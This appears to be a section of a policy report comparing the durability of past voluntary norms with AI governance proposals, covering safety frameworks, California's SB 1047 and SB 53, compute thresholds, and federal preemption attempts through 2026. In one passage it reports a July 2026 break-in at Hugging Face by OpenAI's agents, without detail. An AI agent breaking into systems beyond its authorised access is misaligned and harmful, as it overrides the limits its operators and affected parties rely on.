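| UN cloning declaration, 2005 | UN member states | None, since it binds nobody | Nobody | Britain says it will not follow it, 2005 | Dormant |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | United States and Soviet Union | Low | UN space committee | Soviet orbital weapon, 1967 | In force for over 110 countries |
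| Moon Agreement, 1979 | UN space committee | None yet, possibly high once mining starts | UN space committee | Campaign against it in the United States, 1980 | In force for 17 countries |
| robots.txt, 1994 | Martijn Koster | Low for search engines, higher for AI companies | Nobody formally until the IETF in 2022 | AI crawlers, from about 2023 | Widely used, less reliably obeyed |
| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | Music and electronics industries | Moderate: royalties and copy controls | US Copyright Office | Rio ruling, 1999 | In force, with little effect |
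| French rule on automated decisions, 1978 | French government | Low while courts rarely applied it | French, then other European privacy regulators | SCHUFA ruling, 2023 | Article 22 of the GDPR |

### Which explanations survive the comparison

An organisation that maintains a norm seems to help most when people already have a reason to follow the norm and it needs revising. NIH, for example, relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. But an organisation can't guarantee that a norm will be adopted. W3C worked for years on both P3P and Do Not Track without persuading websites to honour them, and the same UN committee negotiated the widely ratified Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement, which few states have joined. Some norms also last without an organisation, as robots.txt did for 28 years before any standards body adopted it.

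The best evidence that funding conditions or legal backing help a norm last is the contrast between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, along with NIH's control of research money. But biologists observed the 1974 moratorium and search engines obeyed robots.txt without either, and the Audio Home Recording Act became nearly irrelevant even though it was law.

Some laws that support a standard also fail to reach the people whose behaviour matters. A 2002 law required US federal agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies, and the World Privacy Forum points out that P3P was the only standard that qualified. The law did not make shops or advertisers use P3P honestly. California likewise required websites to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track, but a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal.

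How easy a norm was to adopt explains less about whether it lasted than the portfolio strategy might suggest. P3P took little effort to adopt but failed, while the NIH Guidelines lasted despite being burdensome. The low effort even made P3P easier to abuse, because posting a false summary took no more work than posting a true one. The burden also has to be low for the people who must change. Do Not Track required browser makers only to add a setting, but it threatened advertisers' income.

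The 14-day limit on embryo research and the Moon Agreement both restricted something nobody could yet do, but only the limit was widely accepted. Part of the reason may be that Parliament could bind British scientists by majority vote, whereas no UN vote could bind the United States to a treaty it had not joined. Acting before an industry exists therefore helps less when the future industry's home government can refuse to take part.

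A crisis can help people adopt a norm that is already available, as Kingdon and Friedman argued, but it does less to explain why norms last. The SAFARI scandal led to the French law, and Congress passed the Privacy Act soon after Watergate. But the NIH Guidelines and the 14-day limit lasted even though no disaster had prompted them. The cloning declaration is the most direct evidence against crisis as the explanation. Governments negotiated it after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep and a religious group's unproven claim in 2002 to have cloned a baby, but the alarm did not bring them closer to agreement about research.

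The French rule could apply to credit scores because it regulates a kind of decision, whereas the Audio Home Recording Act regulates particular machines and so fits later technology less well. This is a good argument for defining AI rules by what a system does to people. But fit does not fully explain which norms lasted. Do Not Track fits today's web well, and Zimmeck and colleagues show that Chrome still offered the setting in July 2026. The 14-day limit outlasted the technical conditions that had made it easy to follow. Fit is also much easier to recognise afterwards than while drafting a rule.

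Eleven cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example here. Many of the judgements are also debatable, such as whether the royalties on recorders were high.

The cases better fit the simpler explanation that a norm changes behaviour for as long as the people who must comply have a reason to do so. NIH's researchers needed grants, search engines needed the goodwill of websites, and California's businesses fear fines. Advertisers had no comparable reason to honour Do Not Track. If this is right, a government that starts many voluntary measures should expect little from those that cost participants money, however many it starts. Such measures might still supply a design for a later law, as Do Not Track may have done.

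This explanation is drawn from the cases it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on new ones. If it is right, websites will honour Global Privacy Control more often for visitors from states that enforce it than for other visitors. Crawlers run by search engines will also obey robots.txt more often than crawlers that send websites no visitors. Researchers could test the second prediction cheaply by listing hidden pages as off limits in the robots.txt files of a few hundred websites and recording which crawlers fetch them anyway.

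## AI governance proposals and what became of them

AI governance now has enough history to show which early proposals lasted. Starting from a list made before the results were known helps to count the failures too. In *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas (2023) compiled such a list for the Institute for Law & AI, where Winter and Bullock also work. Maas listed proposed policies without ranking them, and estimated that the review covered at best about 70% of the field's work.

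### Eighteen proposals from 2023

The table follows Maas's headings for new policies and institutions, then adds five American and European measures named in the review. A proposal counts as dormant if it still exists but nobody has put it into effect, and as dropped if the people in charge ended it.

| Proposal | What had happened by late 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers pause together when they find dangerous capabilities | Companies made separate promises in 2024 | Altered |
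| A temporary or permanent halt to advanced AI | In a bill before Congress | Dormant |
| Licences, registration and reporting for leading developers | Some reporting, no licences | Altered |
| Safety frameworks | Companies wrote them, then states required them | Adopted |
| Certification of AI companies | Some states chose audits instead | Altered |
| Hardware checks to police training runs | Governments control chip exports but do not police training this way | Dormant |
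| Public trusts for training data | Still an idea | Dormant |
| A US control council or safety board for AI | A federal centre tests models but cannot give orders | Altered |
| A European AI Office | Opened in 2024 | Adopted |
| A shared international research centre | The EU funds shared computing centres of its own | Altered |
| Safety talks between governments | Summits since 2023 | Adopted |
| A safety treaty or global cap on computing power | A 2024 Council of Europe treaty on AI has no such cap | Dormant |
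| An international body to oversee advanced AI | A UN panel that only assesses evidence | Altered |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Never binding | Dormant |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act | Sponsors have introduced it several times | Dormant |
| Biden's 2023 executive order | Trump revoked it in 2025 | Dropped |
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, amended in 2026 | Altered |
| EU AI Liability Directive | The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 | Dropped |

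Companies or governments adopted three of the 18 proposals roughly unchanged and seven in a different form. Six are dormant, and two were dropped. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the separate promises of 2024 could count as a failure to agree on a joint pause.

The three successes required little of the participants and were already under way when Maas wrote, so they are weak evidence that proposing a measure early helps it succeed. A halt to development and a global cap on computing power, which would have restricted companies far more, are both dormant.

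Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after winning the 2024 election. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the directive never applied to anyone. Neither measure was dropped because a review found that it had failed.

The list was also a poor guide to what legislators would do next. According to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, 67 of the 144 AI laws that American states enacted in 2025 dealt with deepfakes. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that the most active subject in 2026 was companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and that states had passed 14 laws on them by July. Maas's section on new proposals covers neither subject, partly because his review concentrates on advanced AI. A government that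 had started a pilot for every proposal in that section would still have missed both.

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks have had the most influence of the 18. In these documents, developers set out how they will find and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set themselves. Four more joined later. METR found published frameworks from only 12 companies in 2025, and nobody could penalise the signatories that had not published one.

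Governments then began to write the idea into law. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 calls for developers of the most powerful models to adopt a framework. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 15 days.

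New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the final version dropped that ban and came much closer to SB 53, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

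Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds the three states' transparency provisions substantially identical. Some of the same wording appears almost unchanged in the Great American AI Act, the federal draft bill of June 2026, 33 months after one company wrote the original policy for itself.

This is the best evidence in AI governance that an early voluntary norm can shape later law. The laws mostly required what the leading developers already did, which fits the explanation that norms last when people have a reason to follow them. It also means the laws probably changed those developers' behaviour very little. The laws may be most useful for stopping companies from abandoning their frameworks later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, the think tank that also published Rinehart's case for waiting, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, partly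 because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

Companies that were never keen on safety frameworks can comply with California's SB 53 without doing much. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework satisfies the law but describes the company's safety practices only in cursory terms. California has no realistic way to demand more.

Illinois's audits may have a similar weakness. The AI company chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. They are supposed to follow generally accepted standards, but the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed ones. Bullock doesn't blame the drafters, and thinks a state government lacks the capacity to run such a technical programme for companies based elsewhere.

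### SB 1047 and its parts

Safety frameworks spread because companies had already written them. SB 1047 influenced later laws even though it never took effect. California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later and then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put much of this into SB 53.

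| Part of SB 1047 | In SB 53 | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written safety plan | Kept, as a published framework | New York and Illinois require one |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept, but with 15 days | New York chose 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Kept, mainly for staff who manage severe risks | Connecticut enacted a version in 2026 |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Kept as a plan | |
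| Independent audits | Left out | Illinois requires them from 2028 |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes | Left out | US senators discussed a similar duty in 2026 |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Left out | A 2026 federal bill would let officials suspend a model |

SB 53 kept the provisions that produce information and left out those that would have let a court or regulator decide that a model was too dangerous. This is close to Casper and colleagues' distinction between process regulation and substantive regulation.

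The history of SB 1047 fits Friedman's and Kingdon's accounts of policy change. The bill failed, but its text was already worked out, and when another chance came, legislators put the parts they could agree on into SB 53. Because SB 1047 never took effect, they had learned which provisions a governor would sign but not which ones made AI safer. SB 53 might also have been written without SB 1047, since by 2025 legislators could have based a reporting law on the companies' own frameworks.

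California returned to audits in 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The governor's office called their standards for independent audits the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, instead counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia.

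### Compute thresholds

All of these laws have to define which developers they cover, and most do so partly by the amount of computing used to train a model. Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act set one of 10²⁵. SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of over $100 million. SB 53 also uses 10²⁶, and its main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue of over $500 million. Trump revoked Biden's order, but California law still uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

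A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as companies spend more on training, because it covers more of them and the models it newly covers may be ordinary. For example, if a developer's largest training run uses a hundredth of the threshold and its computing grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Kolt and colleagues report, the developer will cross the threshold in about three years.

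Meanwhile, better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Companies can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which doesn't increase the computing used in training.

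Policymakers knew that the thresholds would become outdated. Biden's order let the commerce secretary change its threshold, and the European Commission can adjust the EU's. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The annual recommendations could prompt useful revisions, but the department might not produce them. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that some other promised reviews had taken place.

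A revenue threshold protects small companies more reliably than a computing threshold, and it doesn't become outdated when training methods improve. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The requirements of the federal FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

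### The abandoned reporting rule

The computing threshold in the Biden order lasted longer than the reporting rule officials had chosen it for. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations to report every quarter on their plans, security and safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government ask companies for information about industries important to defence. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule went no further.

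This was almost an ideal light measure, since it required very little of the few companies it covered. It still did not last, perhaps because nobody had much reason to defend it. It also depended entirely on one president's order. A government that wants its light measures to last long enough to produce evidence would have to base at least some of them on statutes, which are harder to repeal.

California later adopted a similar requirement. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. For most of 2025, no American law required anything comparable.

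On 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and notes that the company had no chance to contest the decision beforehand. The government had apparently been caught by surprise, and it had to improvise with export controls, which were never designed for AI models. Officials might have learned about such abilities from quarterly reports before the release, but only if someone in government had read and understood them.

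### Whether the Hugging Face break-in revived anything

On Kingdon's account, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 should have helped proposals that were already written. Several did advance in the following months. In September, Sanders and Casar cited the break-in when they announced a bill to pause much AI development. An open letter had asked companies for a pause three and a half years earlier, without success. On 16 September, members of both parties called on House leaders to act on AI at once, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

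Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published the bill's text.

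The timing is not good evidence that the break-in caused any of this. Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos had led her to support the Great American AI Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte published as a draft in early June. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, grew out of that draft, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Illinois's legislature had also passed its audit bill before the break-in.

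The federal proposals became stronger over the summer. The June draft left unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditor found its safeguards inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50. The Senate negotiators were considering a similar power. The break-in may have made such powers easier to propose, but so may the Fable 5 episode in June. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December.

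Legislators found old proposals useful, whatever prompted them to act. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft reused several earlier bipartisan bills. One was a longstanding proposal to make the federal centre that tests AI models permanent by law.

### How many bills, and how many laws

People can reuse old bills with little effort, but legislatures end up with many bills that never become law. MultiState's counts for 2023 to 2025 are the easiest to compare. The 2023 figure comes from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The 2026 bill count comes from Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a summary by a start-up advocacy group. The 2026 law count comes from Babwah Brennen, whose definition of an AI law is slightly broader than MultiState's.

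| Year | State AI bills introduced | State AI laws enacted | Share enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Under 200 | No comparable figure | |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| 2026 | Over 1,500 | 109 by 1 July | Incomplete |

Only 28 of the 144 new laws in 2025 imposed specific requirements on private companies that develop or use AI, about one for every 43 bills introduced. Of the others, 27 required nothing of anyone, 22 applied only to public bodies, and most of the rest penalised particular uses of AI, especially deepfakes.

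Other definitions give quite different totals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. It found 210 in 2025, of which about 20 passed. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a count of 86 bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025. The claims that states have proposed over a thousand AI rules and that they passed about 20 may therefore both be correct.

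Nearly nine-tenths of the bills failed in 2025, almost all of them before anyone had tried them. Committees discarded them because they lacked votes, duplicated another bill or ran out of time, so legislators learned little about how the rules would have worked. The failure rate resembles the one the portfolio strategy expects, but the strategy requires governments to end measures after a trial, and states have done much less of that. In September 2026, California repealed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law on children's data, and replaced it with a similar but stricter one.

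### What the volume costs

Companies bear the cost of reviewing bills even if the bills fail. If a company's lawyer spent an hour on each of 1,500 bills to see whether it mattered to the company, the work would take about three-quarters of a working year, most of it spent on bills that will never become law. A large developer can easily afford this, but a start-up with ten employees can't, so it either pays for a tracking service or doesn't find out about a new rule until somebody complains.

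Once bills pass, the differences between them add to the burden. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, says that their main problem is inconsistency more than any single rule, because a company with users in a dozen states may have a dozen sets of obligations. This example does not measure the cost, which depends on how much the obligations overlap. If all twelve states require the same chatbot notice, the company needs only one, but if the notices differ, it may need a system that detects where each user lives.

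Legislators' time is scarcer than companies' money. California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August 2026, the last day of its session, and the governor then had a month to decide on them. If legislators passed 36 bills in a twelve-hour day, they would have had an average of 20 minutes for each. The bills received more attention than this suggests, because committees had already examined them for months, but members outside those committees had little time to find mistakes.

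Introducing more bills doesn't reliably produce more laws. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* finds that across the five most common subject areas in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. The two states differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that New York would have enacted more laws by considering fewer bills.

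Congress is a clearer case of one subject displacing another. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills. Cruz, whose committee handles many of them, had scheduled a session to work on AI legislation before the August recess, but he cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

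### Three attempts at preemption

Opponents of the many state AI laws have tried to block most of them at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

President Trump tried another route that December. He issued an executive order to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order couldn't repeal state laws, but it could make legislators more cautious. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell by a much smaller proportion, from 121 to 109.

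Babwah Brennen finds no clear sign that Republican states, or those with the most broadband money at stake, held back from legislating more than other states did, and some of the 21 states without new laws were still in session. The order may have affected what states regulated more than whether they regulated. It told officials not to seek preemption of rules on child safety and data centres, and states passed many laws on both.

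The Great American AI Act would have placed a three-year suspension on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, while creating federal rules on transparency and audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, campaign groups and organised labour. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but said it did not justify overriding state safeguards, according to ArcaMax.

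Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far but thinks it would do more harm than good because its preemption is too broad. The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Courts would probably consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. For example, when California banned the sale of certain pork, the Supreme Court treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow the state to give. By that reasoning, the draft could override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce sexual images of children, and perhaps some chatbot laws.

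States would regain their powers after three years unless Congress acted. In that time, at the rate Kolt and colleagues report, the computing power used to train AI models would grow 64- to 125-fold. Bullock expects the most important losses to be laws that states would otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and harder to deny.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would override new state requirements only on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and would leave states free to protect consumers and children. Bullock had called a similar trade very reasonable, in which the federal government would replace only the state laws on catastrophic risk. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Senate negotiators also want to override state laws, but it is unknown how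 many.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think Democratic control could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### Whether the patchwork tests anything

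People who defend the patchwork of state AI laws usually repeat Brandeis's argument that states can try different rules and learn from one another. States certainly copy one another. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and the laws that 14 more states passed in 2026 mostly build on them. Republicans control the government in eight of those 14 states and Democrats in six, so rules that began in two Democratic states quickly won support from both parties.

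However, other states adopted versions of California's chatbot law only a few months after it took effect, too soon to know whether it protected anyone. States have also abandoned ideas without testing them. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have almost disappeared from their agendas, mainly because of their expected cost and political difficulty, and Colorado narrowed its own law before it took effect.

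States learn more from trying different rules when the regulated conduct happens within their borders. California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated decision. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) say in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state has such a ban, although it closely resembles the French rule of 1978. A warehouse company can follow the rule in California and not in Nevada. Researchers could then compare how many workers each state's warehouses dismiss, how many appeal and how many win, which would give other states some evidence for deciding whether to copy the rule.

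The laws on the most powerful models, by contrast, all apply to the same few companies, which cannot easily run one safety programme for California and another for New York. If New York requires a report within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, a developer will probably meet New York's deadline and send the same report to both states. Nobody can then tell what difference the longer deadline would have made. The case for a single national rule is strongest for these developers, because differing state laws add paperwork and produce little evidence about their effects.

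A national rule of that kind would do little for the start-ups that Engine represents, because the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Start-ups are more likely to deal with laws on chatbots, insurance and employment, many of which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the chatbot rules as increasingly fragmented, so a common format for notices and age checks might save small companies more money than preempting the laws on catastrophic risk.

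A single national rule would also stop states from trying measures that Congress could later copy. Congress could copy the text of SB 53 because California had been free to write it. If the FRONTIER Act had been law in 2025, California could not have required frameworks or incident reports, and Illinois could not have added audits. Congress could preserve some of this freedom by setting minimum requirements that states may exceed, but the largest developers would then have to follow the strictest state's rules.
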